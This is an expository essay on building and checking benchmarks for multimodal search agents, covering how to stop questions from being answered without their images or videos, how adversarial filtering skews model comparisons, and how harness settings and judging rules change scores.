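Suppose the designer built eight other lighthouses, and a maritime archive has a photograph of each. A question writer might first try, "The designer of the lighthouse in the image built eight others. In what year did the last keeper leave the one with a single black band?" An agent could identify the banded tower without opening any of these photographs, because official lists of lights describe the color and markings of towers so that sailors can recognize them by day.

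The writer needs a detail that people have little reason to put into words. The ironwork of the railing around the top of the tower might do: "The designer of the lighthouse in the image built eight others. One of them has the same pattern of ironwork in its gallery railing. In what year did its last keeper leave?" The chain of look-ups is now

tower = match(photograph, pictures of(other towers(designer(identify(photograph)))))

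answer = year the last keeper left(tower)

The agent uses the question's photograph twice, first to identify the lighthouse and then to compare railings. The comparison also requires pictures that don't come with the question. An agent given the name "Tarnholm Lighthouse" instead of the photograph would still have to find a picture of Tarnholm's railing and compare it with eight others. The answer is still a year, so a judge can check it as easily as before.

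Several things can go wrong with the new version. The archive's photographs may be too blurred to show the ironwork, or two towers may have the same railing. If several of the towers lost their keepers in the same year, an agent could choose the wrong tower and still give the right answer. Even if all the years differ, an agent that ignores the photographs and picks a tower at random will be right one time in eight. Asking for two towers with matching railings would reduce this to one in 28, but an agent that found only one of them would fail.

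The writer should also record the intermediate findings: Tarnholm, its designer, the eight towers, the matching tower and the year. If an agent gets the first three but names the wrong tower, the tester knows to check how it compared the railings.

Writing this question takes far more work than writing the converted one, which needed one photograph and seven model calls. Someone has to study nine photographs and read whatever the web has on eight towers, and may then find that a local history society has already described the railings, so the question can be answered from text alone.

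## Checking that images cannot be bypassed

Someone writing a question about the railings of nine lighthouses cannot read every page that might describe them. A more practical check is to give a model the question without, for example, the picture or the search tools, and see whether it still answers correctly. What to remove depends on the shortcut being tested. The model may remember the answer from training, one reverse image search may lead to a page that states it, or the wording of the question may be enough to find it with a text search.

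### Answers the model remembers

To check whether a model is answering from memory, testers run it in the tool-free setting, where it gets the question and its images but no search tools. A correct answer must then come from training, from the images themselves or from luck.

When Tao and colleagues tested models on the 311 MMSearch-Plus questions without tools, o3 got 15.1% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.6%, GPT-5 10.3% and the open model Qwen-2.5-VL-72B 0%. They treat Qwen's score as confirmation that the questions are hard to answer from memory, which seems too generous because o3 got 47 right. A weak model's low score without tools mostly shows that the model is weak, so the test needs the strongest model available.

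Nine models took *BrowseComp-V³* without tools and scored between 1.0% and 12.0%. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, and GPT-5.2 scored 6.0%. The process scores are less reassuring, because Gemini 3 Flash averaged 40.8% of the required intermediate findings without tools and only 47.4% with them. Most of its process score probably reflects memory, so a tester who uses process scores as evidence of search should also measure them without tools.

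More of VisBrowse-Bench can be answered without tools. Zhang and colleagues write that every model did poorly without them, but Gemini 3 Flash answered 55 of the 169 questions (32.5%) correctly that way, and only 66 with all five tools.

The usual remedy is adversarial filtering, which means testing draft questions on leading models and changing or dropping any that the models can answer without searching. The MMSearch-Plus annotators tested their questions on at least two proprietary models. When a model succeeded, they could blur or mask the part of the picture that revealed the answer. They discarded questions that stayed easy.

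Filtering with a single attempt per question can miss questions that a model sometimes answers from memory. If a model recalls an answer in one attempt out of five, the question has a 0.8 probability of surviving one attempt, but only a 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, probability of surviving five.

Even a thorough filter becomes less effective as newer models train on more recent data. Tao and colleagues found that newer models began to recognize what some of their pictures showed and could answer those questions without search, and they plan to refresh the benchmark regularly. MMSearch is a year older, and more of its questions seem to have become answerable this way. In tests by Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 18.7% of MMSearch's image questions without tools. *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 39.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

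Memory may not explain all of that difference. On BrowseComp-VL without tools, the six models Geng and colleagues tested scored between 0.5% and 9.6%, whereas Zeng and colleagues got 29.6% from Qwen3-VL-30B and 43.1% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better models probably explain some of the gap, but it is large enough that the prompts or the judge may have contributed too. Running the tool-free test with one's own prompts and judge is safer than relying on a published score.

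To separate memory from search, Tao and colleagues also report results on the 239 questions that none of their models answered correctly without tools. With text search, o3 correctly answered 37.0% of the full set and 31.4% of this subset, which works out to 115 and 75 questions. The other 40 correct answers came from the 72 questions that at least one model could answer without searching. The subset measures search better than the full set does, but mainly for the models used to define it, because a newer model may answer some of the 239 questions from memory.

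### Pages that one image search finds

Tao and colleagues complain that a page found by image search often states the answer to an MMSearch question. This is partly because many of the benchmark's pictures show one prominent thing, which a reverse image search can easily match.

Zeng and colleagues measured this by varying what they gave the model. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy. In the last two rows, a caption written by another model replaces the question's image.

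| What Gemini 2.5 Pro had | MMSearch | BrowseComp-VL | VDR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| question and image | 39.8% | 43.1% | 8.2% |
| the same, plus one whole-image search | 50.3% | 42.6% | 9.8% |
| the same, plus text search | 57.3% | 49.9% | 5.4% |
| the same, plus both kinds of search | 69.6% | 52.9% | 10.6% |
| question and caption | 28.1% | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| question, caption and text search | 33.3% | 43.9% | 5.2% |

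On MMSearch, searching once with the whole image raised Gemini's accuracy by 10.5 points. The smaller Qwen3-VL-30B started at 18.7%, less than half of Gemini's score, and reached 66.7% with both kinds of search. The percentages appear to refer to MMSearch's 171 image questions, in which case Qwen finished only five questions behind Gemini. Since two such different models ended up so close, the search engine probably accounts for most of their accuracy.

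Whole-image search did nothing for Gemini on BrowseComp-VL, where the answer is usually several steps away from the picture. On VDR-Bench it did very little. (The VDR-Bench scores fit a run on 500 of the 2,000 questions, which makes each one uncertain by two or three points, so the small differences in that column could be noise.)

VDR-Bench resists whole-image search because of how its annotators chose their targets. They cut individual objects, logos, landmarks and people out of busy pictures and searched with each crop. A model compared the results with the crop, and people then checked that searching with the whole picture wouldn't easily reveal the target's name. Zeng and colleagues wrote a question about the target only after these checks, then extended it with further steps.

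An agent can use the same method to answer. With text search and a tool that searches with crops, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.2%. When it was also instructed to keep cropping and checking over several rounds, it scored 30.0%. The other four models gained between 4.0 and 7.4 points from the same instructions. This is fairly good evidence that cropping matters on VDR-Bench, but the instructions also encouraged deeper reasoning about the results, which may explain part of the gain.

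Another remedy is to use pictures that a whole-image search can't identify. The MMSearch-Plus annotators looked for these, with partial success. Tao and colleagues gave each model summaries of the top ten results of a whole-image search, and no other tools. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, which had scored zero, now scored 13.5%, so about 42 questions were still open to this shortcut. (Gemini wrote the summaries and may have added something of its own.)

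He, Yue and colleagues (2026) built *VistaHop*, a benchmark of 600 questions with one picture each, and also tested agents on previously unpublished pictures that reverse image search doesn't index. An agent can't match such a picture directly, at least until someone posts it online and a search engine indexes it.

### Questions whose wording is enough

He and colleagues give an example from an earlier benchmark. The question asks on which dates in April 2025 visitors could tour Coast Guard and Navy ships "in this area", and the agent is supposed to identify the area from the picture. But few ports are likely to have held such an event that month, so a text search for the ships and the month will probably find the dates.

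Details that make a question precise can have the same effect. Suppose the world has 10,000 lighthouses, and a question describes the one in its picture as first lit in the 1880s (true of 1 in 10), painted with a black band (1 in 50) and once kept by a woman (1 in 20). If these facts are independent, the expected number of lighthouses that fit is

10,000 × 1/10 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1

An agent with good enough text sources no longer needs the picture.

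Zhang and colleagues print a question from VisBrowse-Bench that has this weakness. Its picture is a poster for the film *Iron Man*, and the agent has to identify the person at the top right, who starred in a critically acclaimed film in 2023. The agent then has to say who played the character dressed in black in a conversation by the lake in Princeton. The year and the lake point to *Oppenheimer* without the poster. Claude Opus 4.6 cropped the poster once and then, before any search, named the film and both actors in the conversation. It only had to find out which of the two men wore black, and a guess would be right half the time.

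The most direct test is to delete the image, keep the question's wording, and let the agent search for text. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this test, as all their settings keep the question's image. Zeng and colleagues' use of captions is closer to it, but a caption can include the name that the image was meant to hide.

On MMSearch with text search, replacing the image with a caption lowered Gemini's score by 24 points, so the image clearly mattered for that model. Qwen3-VL-30B's score fell by only 2.9 points, from 40.9% to 38.0%. Tongyi DeepResearch, a text-only search model, scored 45.0% with captions, higher than Qwen's score with images. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models can often do without the visual evidence in these older benchmarks. On MMSearch, the Qwen and Tongyi results support that conclusion much better than the Gemini result does.

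VistaHop has a cleaner control, in which one model, the solver, tries each draft question without its picture. A second model judges whether the solver succeeded and whether the question is ambiguous, and a third rewrites the question if necessary. The solver found a shortcut in 27.1% of the drafts. VistaHop allowed up to three rounds of rewriting and discarded the questions that still failed, which made up 8.5% of the drafts in that check. On the finished benchmark, accuracy without the picture was 2.7%. Seven models that had the picture but no tools averaged 8.8%.

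He and colleagues claim only that the text alone doesn't *reliably* give the answer, which is fair, since a few correct guesses are unavoidable. But they describe the solver as working from the question alone, which suggests it had no search tool. A model might fail to recall when some naval ships were open to visitors, but then find the dates with one text search. Removing the image and allowing text search is therefore the stricter test.

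They did use search to check for unnecessary clues. They removed one clue at a time from the wording, looked for other routes to the answer, and let an agent with the picture and search tools try the shortened question. This check found redundant clues in 18.6% of the drafts. Removing them helps with overdescribed questions like the one about the lighthouse, because every extra clue narrows a text search.

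He and colleagues also measured how much the picture changes the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. For an answer *t*, a question *q*, its image *I* and a heavily masked copy *I*ₘ, the score is

*s* = log *p*(*t* | *q*, *I*) − log *p*(*t* | *q*, *I*ₘ)

A score of zero means that masking the image made no difference. A score of 0.182 means that the answer is only 1.2 times as likely with the original image as with the masked one, and every question at or below that score was inspected. The median score in the finished benchmark is 0.770, which means that the answer is about 2.2 times as likely with the original image.

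This score can reveal some dependence on the picture even when the model gets the answer wrong both times. But a doubled probability may only have risen from one in a million to two in a million, and the threshold applies to one model, Qwen3-VL-32B. The method also requires the probability the model gives a chosen answer, which the commercial services available to He and colleagues didn't provide in usable form.

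None of these tests covers pictures that the agent has to find. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the 300 test questions in *ModalSearcher* into 100 that need only the images supplied at the start and 200 that require a search for new ones. They hide names in the questions and don't tell the agent to look for a picture, but they acknowledge that these measures alone don't rule out finding the answer through text. For questions that require an image search, as for the one about the railings, the tester has to withhold the retrieved images and compare the results with and without them. The difference is the multimodal gap.

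### Tool calls as a symptom

Counting tool calls takes much less compute than running an agent again, because the saved records already contain them. Text searches make up 62% of WebWatcher's tool calls on BrowseComp-VL, which suggests that the images matter little after the first step. This doesn't prove that they do, because one image search can supply the fact on which the next ten text searches depend.

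The share of text searches also depends on the agent. On VisBrowse-Bench, which was designed to make images indispensable, text search made up 72.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's calls and 25.4% of Claude Opus 4.6's. An agent that relies heavily on text search can still benefit from image tools. Kimi K2.5 used text search for 55.7% of its calls and GPT-5.2 for 41.3%, but image tools raised Kimi K2.5's score by 19.5 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.4.

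Sometimes an agent makes few image searches because it has misjudged what it needs. Tao and colleagues inspected ten questions that o3 answered correctly when given image search results but incorrectly when it chose its own tools. In nine of them, o3 never ran an image search when the choice was its own. It probably failed because it lacked the images, so a low number of image searches does not show that a question can be answered without them.

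### What filtering does to comparisons

Adversarial filtering lowers the scores of the models it uses, by design. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, are tested on 1,000 draft questions. Each answers 150 from memory, 50 of them in common, and 30% of the rest by searching, so both score 40.5%. If the tester removes only the questions that A answers from memory, 850 remain. A now scores 30%. B still answers 100 from memory and another 225 by searching, so it scores 38.2%. B appears to be about eight points better at search, although the two models are equally good.

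MMSearch-Plus shows a mild version of this. Without tools, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score zero on its "difficult" questions by definition, while GPT-5 scores 2.8% (6 of 217). On the "easy" questions, the bias is upward. Without tools, o3 scores 50.0%, Gemini 35.1% and GPT-5 27.7%, partly because a question counted as easy only if o3 or Gemini had answered it.

The earlier filtering may have had a similar effect. Tao and colleagues name GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not o3, among the models that had answered draft questions without searching. If the annotators filtered mainly against those three, o3's higher score without tools on the whole benchmark may be partly due to its not being used in the filtering.

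One solution is to filter with models that won't be in the comparison, preferably from several developers. Another is to remove every question that any of the compared models can answer without tools. That treats the models more evenly, but each new model can shrink the set, and the tester then has to recalculate all the earlier scores.

### A checklist

1. Run every question five times in the tool-free setting, using the strongest model available and the same judge as in the main test. Record process scores as well as accuracy.
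2. Search with each whole question image and check the first ten results for the answer. If it is there, replace the picture or ask about a smaller part of it.
3. Delete the question's image and let an agent use text search. Read the record of every correct run to distinguish lucky guesses from a usable route.
4. Remove the clues in the wording one at a time, and cut any that the question doesn't need.
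5. If the question depends on images found during the search, withhold those images too.
6. If an agent rarely uses its image tools, read some of its successful runs and some of its failures before blaming the questions.
7. Publish the names of the models used for filtering, the date and the number of attempts, with scores from before and after.
8. Repeat the tool-free test for each new model, and report the result next to its score with tools.

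## Using video, charts and changing web pages as evidence

A video gives an agent more ways to avoid the visual evidence than a photograph does. It comes with a title, a description and often a transcript of the speech, and any of these may contain the answer. A video is also harder to use as evidence, because the agent has to find the right video, then the right moment in it, and then read the frame.

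Suppose a recording of a brass band's winning performance is online, and the question is how many players stand up for the final march. The agent has to find this recording among others of the same contest, go to the last few minutes and count. But if the commentator mentions that the trombones are standing, an agent with the transcript can answer "three" without watching, because brass bands usually have three trombones.

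### Finding the right video

*Video-Browser* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Video-BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests all three steps. Its 660 questions contain only text. Annotators started with a video, wrote a question about one clip, and then replaced the obvious search terms with indirect descriptions. The 330 level 1 questions still give explicit clues, such as a date or a word from the title. The 246 level 2 questions don't, and the 84 level 3 questions require several sources.

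Agents answer 210 of the questions by searching the live web and the other 450 by searching a fixed pool of 12,455 videos. The pool's search engine indexes only titles, descriptions, channel names and tags, so it can't match anything that appears only in the picture.

The table shows results on these 450 questions. For the first column of figures, the testers gave each model the right videos. For the other two, an agent built on the same model had to search. A level 3 question counts as "found" if the search returned at least one of the videos needed to answer it.

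| Model | Accuracy with the right videos supplied | Accuracy when searching | Target video found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.6% | 11.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0% | 27.8% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 39.8% | 43.6% |

All three models lose far more accuracy by having to search than by misreading videos. The loss from searching depends partly on the search engine. When the query was the unaltered question, the word-matching engine used in these tests put a target video in its top ten results for 7.2% of questions, while an engine that compares meanings did so for 48.5%. Liang, Shu and colleagues chose word matching because an outside agent can't build its own index of a whole video site. This is reasonable, but the sites' own search engines may well do better than word matching.

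Some correct answers probably didn't come from the target videos. Liang, Shu and colleagues also built their own agent, which, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, found a target video for 46.4% of questions and answered 45.1% of all questions correctly. If every correct answer came from a target video, the agent answered 97% of the questions for which it found one, compared with Gemini's 82.7% when it had all the target videos. The videos the agent found may have been easier than average, or it may have used memory or other videos. Running Gemini on the same questions without tools would help distinguish these explanations.

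### How much watching the questions require

The Video-Browser agent examines only a few videos closely. For each search result, the model sees the title and other text, plus 18 small frames spread across the video. It picks one video per round, for up to three rounds, and then examines its picks using 128 evenly spaced frames and a transcript for each.

The median video in the pool lasts 1.6 minutes, so 128 frames are about 0.75 seconds apart. In an hour-long video they are 28 seconds apart, and a scoreboard that is visible for three seconds has about a one in nine chance of appearing in any of them. More frames would help, but they use more tokens. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the quick look takes about 2,000 tokens per video and the closer look about 21,000. With Gemini, the closer look takes 142,500.

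To measure what the frames contribute, Liang, Shu and colleagues ran their agent on Qwen3-VL-8B with different inputs. It scored 27.3% with all inputs, 19.8% without transcripts and 9.8% without frames. The multimodal gap, which is the drop from removing frames, is 17.5 points, or about 79 questions. The agent found the target videos about equally often in all three runs, so nearly all of the loss came after the search. This gap is good evidence that the questions need video, at least for a small model. It might be smaller for a stronger model, which could infer more from the transcripts or remember more.

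An agent can still often identify the target from titles alone. When the target was among the ten search results, Qwen picked it out 57.4% of the time from the text alone and 75.3% of the time with the frames as well. Without the decoys that Liang, Shu and colleagues added, the target would often have been the only result on the right topic, and the text would have been even more useful.

They made the decoys by having Qwen reject videos that didn't contain the answer, first from their text and then from 16 frames. Of 707 videos that Qwen had rejected from the text, it decided that 40 did contain the answer once it saw the frames. (Some of these may have been Qwen's mistakes.)

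### When the tester supplies the video

Several benchmarks from 2026 give the agent the video and test what it can find out from there. This makes the search easier, but the model may recognize what the video shows and answer from memory.

*Video-DeepResearch* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 57% of the questions in an earlier benchmark, VideoDR, while averaging only 0.12 text searches or page visits per question and never using the visual tools. The paper attributes this score to memory. But GPT-5 also had the video, or frames from it, as input, so the result shows only that it hardly needed the web. Testing it without the video would show whether it used what it saw. VideoDR-Bench, the paper's own set of 200 questions, excludes questions that a model could answer without tools. On it, GPT-5 scored 48.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.0%.

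*VideoSearcher* (2026) also excludes questions that either the video or the web can answer alone, but relies on human annotators to spot them. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedVDR*, point out that such judgments depend on what the checker knows. They tested models on each draft question with neither the video nor the web, with only the video, and with only the web. Reviewers then read every successful attempt and removed the question if the model had used memory, or had read the answer directly from on-screen text or a speech transcript. These checks removed 24% of the drafts. Liang, Wang and colleagues published no scores for the finished benchmark without the video, so its multimodal gap is unknown.

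On the final 100 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76% and human experts 90%. The agents also had to list the video segments and web passages that supported their answers. For 43 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's list supported none of the required facts from the video. It got only 24 questions wrong, so it answered at least 19 correctly without listing evidence for any of the required video facts. It may have watched the right segment and failed to list it, or it may have found a shortcut. Some underreporting is normal, since the experts' lists covered only 77.2% of the required video facts on average.

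### Charts and figures

A chart can contain a value that isn't written anywhere. To read it, an agent has to compare positions in the picture. Suppose the vertical axis of a bar chart has 0 at pixel row 400 and 50 at row 150, and the top of a bar is at row 235. The value is

50 × (400 − 235) / (400 − 150) = 33

A one-pixel error changes this answer by 0.2. If the harness shrinks the chart to a quarter of its height, the same error changes it by 0.8. The question therefore needs an accepted range, such as 32 to 34. The writer should set that range after viewing the chart at the size the agent will see. The writer should also check the paper's tables, its appendix and any published data file, since any of them might state the number.

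The academic questions in MMSearch-Plus use charts differently: Tao and colleagues give the agent a screenshot of a figure or table from a research paper, and the agent has to identify the paper. On these questions, o3 scored 6% without search, 18% with image search, 48% with text search and 50% with both. The percentages fit a set of 50 questions, in which case adding image search to text search gave o3 only one more correct answer.

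Figures contain words, such as axis labels and the names of methods, which o3 could presumably read and search for as text. Human testers scored only 20%. A high score on these questions is good evidence that an agent can trace a figure to its source, but much weaker evidence that it can find a chart it hasn't seen and read a value from it. A question writer could test that by describing the paper in words and asking for the height of an unlabeled bar.

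### Evidence that tools cannot reach

Like Zhang and colleagues, *BrowseComp-V³* objects to the videos and special files in MM-BrowseComp and MMSearch-Plus. It argues that such evidence makes a test unfair and hard to reproduce. It calls the problem frequent but doesn't count the affected questions, and its comparison table rates both benchmarks as partly meeting its standard for public evidence.

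Liang, Shu and colleagues argue for including video, though not in reply to this criticism. Demonstrations, lectures and recordings of events often contain information that exists nowhere else, so an agent that can't watch them can't answer questions that depend on that information. A benchmark without such evidence covers only the part of the web that current tools can already read.

To settle this, a tester has to separate mistakes in what the agent sees from limits on what its tools can fetch. Two failed runs of the Video-Browser agent show the difference. In one, the agent found the right scene in a film but mistook a can of Coca-Cola for Dr Pepper, an error that better vision would help prevent. In the other, it had to give a basketball player's points total for one game. It found the right clip and identified Kyle Lowry, but neither the frames nor the transcript gave his total. This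 question needs a text search tool, because the total is probably in a written record of the game and the agent seems to have had only videos to search.

*BrowseComp-V³* also groups videos with proprietary documents in its criticism, but they are different problems. A tester can add a tool that makes a public video reachable, but not one that opens a document the public has no right to read.

It is probably best to keep questions that depend on public videos, label each question with the tools it requires, and report two scores. Suppose a harness can fetch the evidence for 70% of the questions, and the agent answers 42% of the full set correctly without any lucky guesses. Its accuracy on the reachable questions is

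0.42 / 0.70 = 60%

The 60% is more useful for comparing models in the same harness, and the 42% for deciding whether to rely on the whole system.

### When pages and videos change

Evidence may become unavailable over time because owners delete videos, editors replace photographs, and websites move their pages. Questions with long search paths are most at risk because they depend on more pages. If each page has a 95% chance of remaining usable for a year (an invented figure), a question that needs four pages has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of remaining answerable after one year and a 66% chance after two.

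A page can also drop out of the agent's search results while it is still online. The *BrowseComp-V³* harness returns only the top five results, so the agent needs another query to find a page that slips to sixth place. This could easily affect scores. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote queries for the word-matching engine in Video-BrowseComp, a target video was in the top five for 24.5% of questions and in the top ten for 29.9%, so the best-placed target ranked between sixth and tenth for about one question in twenty.

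People often upload copies of a video at new addresses, so a scorer that checks only addresses would mark a correct copy as wrong. The agent in *Beyond Closed-Pool Video Retrieval* (2026) therefore compares the content of two videos when their addresses don't match.

Stored copies, like the fixed pool of pictures in InterLV-Search, are the most direct remedy. *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?* (2026) uses the fixed video collection of an existing search competition, so agents can also be compared with archived results from human experts under the same time limits. But copyright limits what testers can share. Liang, Shu and colleagues release the text that their search engine indexes, but they redistribute a video only if its license allows it. Other testers get identifiers and scripts for rebuilding the collection. They can repeat the searches exactly but can't recover the frames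 of a video that its owner has since deleted.

Question writers can also choose facts that don't change, as in *BrowseComp-V³*. This keeps the reference answer correct, although the page that supports it may still disappear. Long-settled facts have also had more time to get into training data, so tool-free scores are especially important for these questions.

Refreshing a benchmark regularly, as Tao and colleagues promise to do for MMSearch-Plus, deals with both dead pages and remembered answers, but scores from before and after a refresh aren't comparable. Testers can rerun older models on the new questions if the developers still offer those models. It also helps to keep some questions unchanged, because testers can then compare a model's scores on the kept and new questions to see whether the new ones are harder.

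Stored copies are better for comparing agents, and a smaller live test can show whether the results carry over to the open web. Video-BrowseComp has both, but its published scores can't be used to check this because the two tests used different questions and different models. The best live score was 26.2%, from the Video-Browser agent running on GPT-5.1, compared with 45.1% on the stored videos. A tester should run the same agent on the same questions in both tests, and save the search results and pages from every run with their dates. If an agent later fails a question it used to answer, these records will show whether the evidence disappeared or the agent overlooked it.

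## Setting up the agent and scoring its answers

Evidence that is online and easy to find may still not reach the agent. For example, if the page reader stops after a fixed number of characters, the model never receives a fact near the bottom of a long page. After the search, a judge decides whether the answer is right, and the judging rules also vary. Either the agent's setup or the judging rules can change a score by more than the gap between two leading models.

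### Limits on what the agent sees

Wu and colleagues publish detailed settings for the main harness they use on VisSearch-Bench. It has the five usual tools and these limits:

| Setting | Limit |
|---|---|
| Results per search | 5 |
| Text from one web page | 12,000 characters |
| Longest side of an image | 1,536 pixels |
| Images per task, including the question's own images and any crops | 20 |
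| Enlargement of a crop | 4 times |
| Search rounds | 30 |
| Tool calls | 60, with at most 4 per round |

Twelve thousand characters is about 2,000 words of English, and many encyclopedia articles are several times as long. The usual alternative is a summary by a second model, which can cover the whole page but may omit a detail the agent needs. *DeepVoyager-VL* (2026) introduces a harness that uses such summaries and a set of agents trained to work in it. In its tests, removing the summaries lowered the accuracy of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 39.3% to 32.3% on BrowseComp-V3, but only from 36.0% to 35.0% on VDR-Bench.

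Shrinking an image to fit the size limit can remove small details. Suppose the brass band portrait is 6,000 pixels wide and the flugelhorn takes up 120 of them. Once the harness has shrunk the portrait to 1,536 pixels wide, the flugelhorn is about 31 pixels wide. A crop that shows it at four times that size brings it back to about 120 pixels, but restores the lost detail only if the harness cuts the crop from the original file. Enlarging the shrunken copy leaves the flugelhorn blurry, so a tester should check which file the cropping tool uses.

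The budget of 20 images runs out quickly. With one image in the question, three image searches that return five pictures each bring the total to 16, leaving room for four more pictures or crops. In a successful run on the task with twelve museum objects, the agent made twelve crops, searched with each one and opened twelve museum records, using 36 of its 60 calls. The question image and the crops took up 13 of the 20 places, so the agent had little chance to compare pictures and presumably identified most of the objects from the titles and source pages of the search results.

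The *DeepVoyager-VL* harness returns only an address and a caption for each picture it finds, and the agent then chooses which pictures to view. This saves space during a long visual search, but a poor caption can lead the agent to skip the picture it needs.

### How long the agent may search

Step limits are hard to compare because a "round" means different things in different harnesses. BrowseComp-V3 allows 20 rounds, Wu and colleagues allow 30, and DeepVoyager-VL allows 50. DeepVoyager-VL's 50 rounds may not allow more searching than Tao and colleagues' 20, because Tao and colleagues let a model send three to five text queries per round, for up to 100 in total. VisSearch-Bench has a limit of 60 calls, which an agent making four calls per round reaches after 15 rounds.

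Allowing the agent more turns helps on some benchmarks. *DeepVoyager-VL* lists published scores for LMM-Searcher, an agent trained for long searches, with limits of 30 and 100 turns. The higher limit raised its accuracy from 22.3% to 30.1% on MM-BrowseComp and from 42.0% to 48.3% on VisBrowse-Bench. On MMSearch, where searches are short, it changed accuracy by only 1.3 points.

The benefit of extra rounds also depends on the model. *BrowseComp-V³* reports that they helped the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B more than its 8B version. Tao and colleagues stopped Qwen-2.5-VL-72B after ten rounds because it gained nothing from further rounds in pilot tests.

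A turn limit mainly affects agents that come near it. Zhang and colleagues tell their agents to answer within 15 turns. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 12.7 turns and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 12.3, so the limit probably cut many of their searches short. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.5, so a higher limit would hardly have affected it.

Tao and colleagues found more search calls in incorrect runs than in correct ones. Hard questions both take longer and fail more often, so this doesn't show that long searches cause wrong answers.

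The tester also has to decide what happens when the agent runs out of rounds. Wu and colleagues call the model once more and ask for a final answer based on the evidence so far. Without this call, every unfinished search would count as wrong, even if the agent had already found the answer.

### The same model in different harnesses

Several teams have run GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMSearch-Plus. The table combines Tao and colleagues' results with a comparison in *DeepVoyager-VL*, which took the figures for the two other harnesses, and its own tool-free figures, from earlier papers. (Some of the researchers behind VDR-Bench also built Vision-DeepResearch.)

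| Set-up | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No tools, Tao and colleagues | 10.3% | 10.6% |
| No tools, figures in *DeepVoyager-VL* | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| Vision-DeepResearch harness | 17.2% | 22.2% |
| LMM-Searcher harness | 34.8% | 28.1% |
| Tao and colleagues' harness, with numbered boxes | 35.4% | 27.7% |
| DeepVoyager-VL harness | 50.8% | 33.4% |

GPT-5's best score with tools is almost three times its worst. The ranking of the models also changes. Gemini leads GPT-5 by five points in the Vision-DeepResearch harness, but GPT-5 leads by more than 17 points in DeepVoyager-VL's.

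The range of more than 33 points is hard to explain without a large effect from the harness, but the harness doesn't account for all of it. GPT-5's two scores without tools differ by almost nine points, so the prompts, the judge or the model's settings must have differed. The live web may also have changed between the tests with tools.

Wu and colleagues give a cleaner comparison because they ran the same models on the same tasks in two frameworks, ReAct and DeerFlow. ReAct is a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls. DeerFlow, which is open source, adds written reports between stages of the search. In the runs that Wu and colleagues print, a researcher component searches and summarizes its findings, and the next stage builds on that summary.

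The table gives the number of tasks each system solved.

| Task family | GPT-5.5, ReAct | GPT-5.5, DeerFlow | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ReAct | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, DeerFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-wise search (68) | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sequential search (34) | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Hybrid wide–deep search (34) | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Look-alikes (34) | 13 | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| Visual-structure-guided search (34) | 17 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
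| All (204) | 52 (25.49%) | 41 (20.10%) | 15 (7.35%) | 22 (10.78%) |

Wu and colleagues conclude that neither framework is best for every model. The totals support this, but Qwen's advantage with DeerFlow comes entirely from the look-alikes. On the other 170 tasks, it solved 14 with ReAct and 10 with DeerFlow. Qwen solved only one look-alike with ReAct, while the five other open models they ran with it solved between 11 and 15 each. This suggests that something went wrong with Qwen's tool use or its answers on those tasks. I would want to see the run records before recommending DeerFlow for smaller models.

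One printed run shows how DeerFlow's reports can lead to a wrong answer. Qwen had to name the workshop inside Somerset House, but an early report named a workshop in an unrelated library. The researcher component later flagged the mistake, and another search returned the correct name. But the next report repeated the wrong name, and so did the final answer.

*BrowseComp-V³* compares its own harness, OmniSeeker, with the developers' web products in their strongest reasoning modes. GPT-5.2 scored 36.0% in OmniSeeker and 39.1% in OpenAI's product, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22.7% in OmniSeeker and 18.3% in Anthropic's. (The Gemini scores, 23.7% and 22.9%, come from different models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, so they say little about the harness.)

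The paper concludes that OmniSeeker performs about as well as the commercial systems. That is fair for the averages, but the results differ widely by subject. GPT-5.2 got 25 of the 50 science questions right in OmniSeeker and 13 in the product. It got 14 of the 50 technology questions right in OmniSeeker and 24 in the product.

A prospective buyer should test the product itself, with its own tools and interface. To compare models, one should run them all in the same harness and preferably check the result in a second, since the first may happen to suit one model.

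### Whether numbered boxes help

Tao and colleagues use numbered boxes that the agent can enlarge or search with. This is a form of set-of-mark, a method of labeling parts of an image so that a model can refer to them by number. In the first turn, the model gets the plain image and a copy with the boxes and numbers drawn on it.

With the boxes, o3's accuracy rose from 36.0% to 37.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 23.8% to 27.7%, and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B's from 6.1% to 7.1%. Tao and colleagues call these gains consistent. They are consistent in direction but small, and individual answers changed far more than overall accuracy did.

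Of the 311 questions, Gemini got 74 right without the boxes and 86 with them, a net gain of 12. Tao and colleagues report that 39 of its correct answers were new, so it must also have lost about 27 that it had before:

39 − 27 = 12

For o3, 42 correct answers were new. Its total rose by only 5, from 112 to 117, so it lost about 37.

Suppose the boxes made no difference and the answers changed only because models search a little differently each time. Each changed answer would then be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like a coin toss. Gemini's result is equivalent to 39 heads in 66 tosses. The expected number is 33, with a standard deviation of

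√66 / 2 ≈ 4.1

so 39 is about 1.5 standard deviations above it. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 18% of the time by chance. For o3, the split of 42 to 37 is well within what chance would produce, and a split at least as uneven would happen about 65% of the time.

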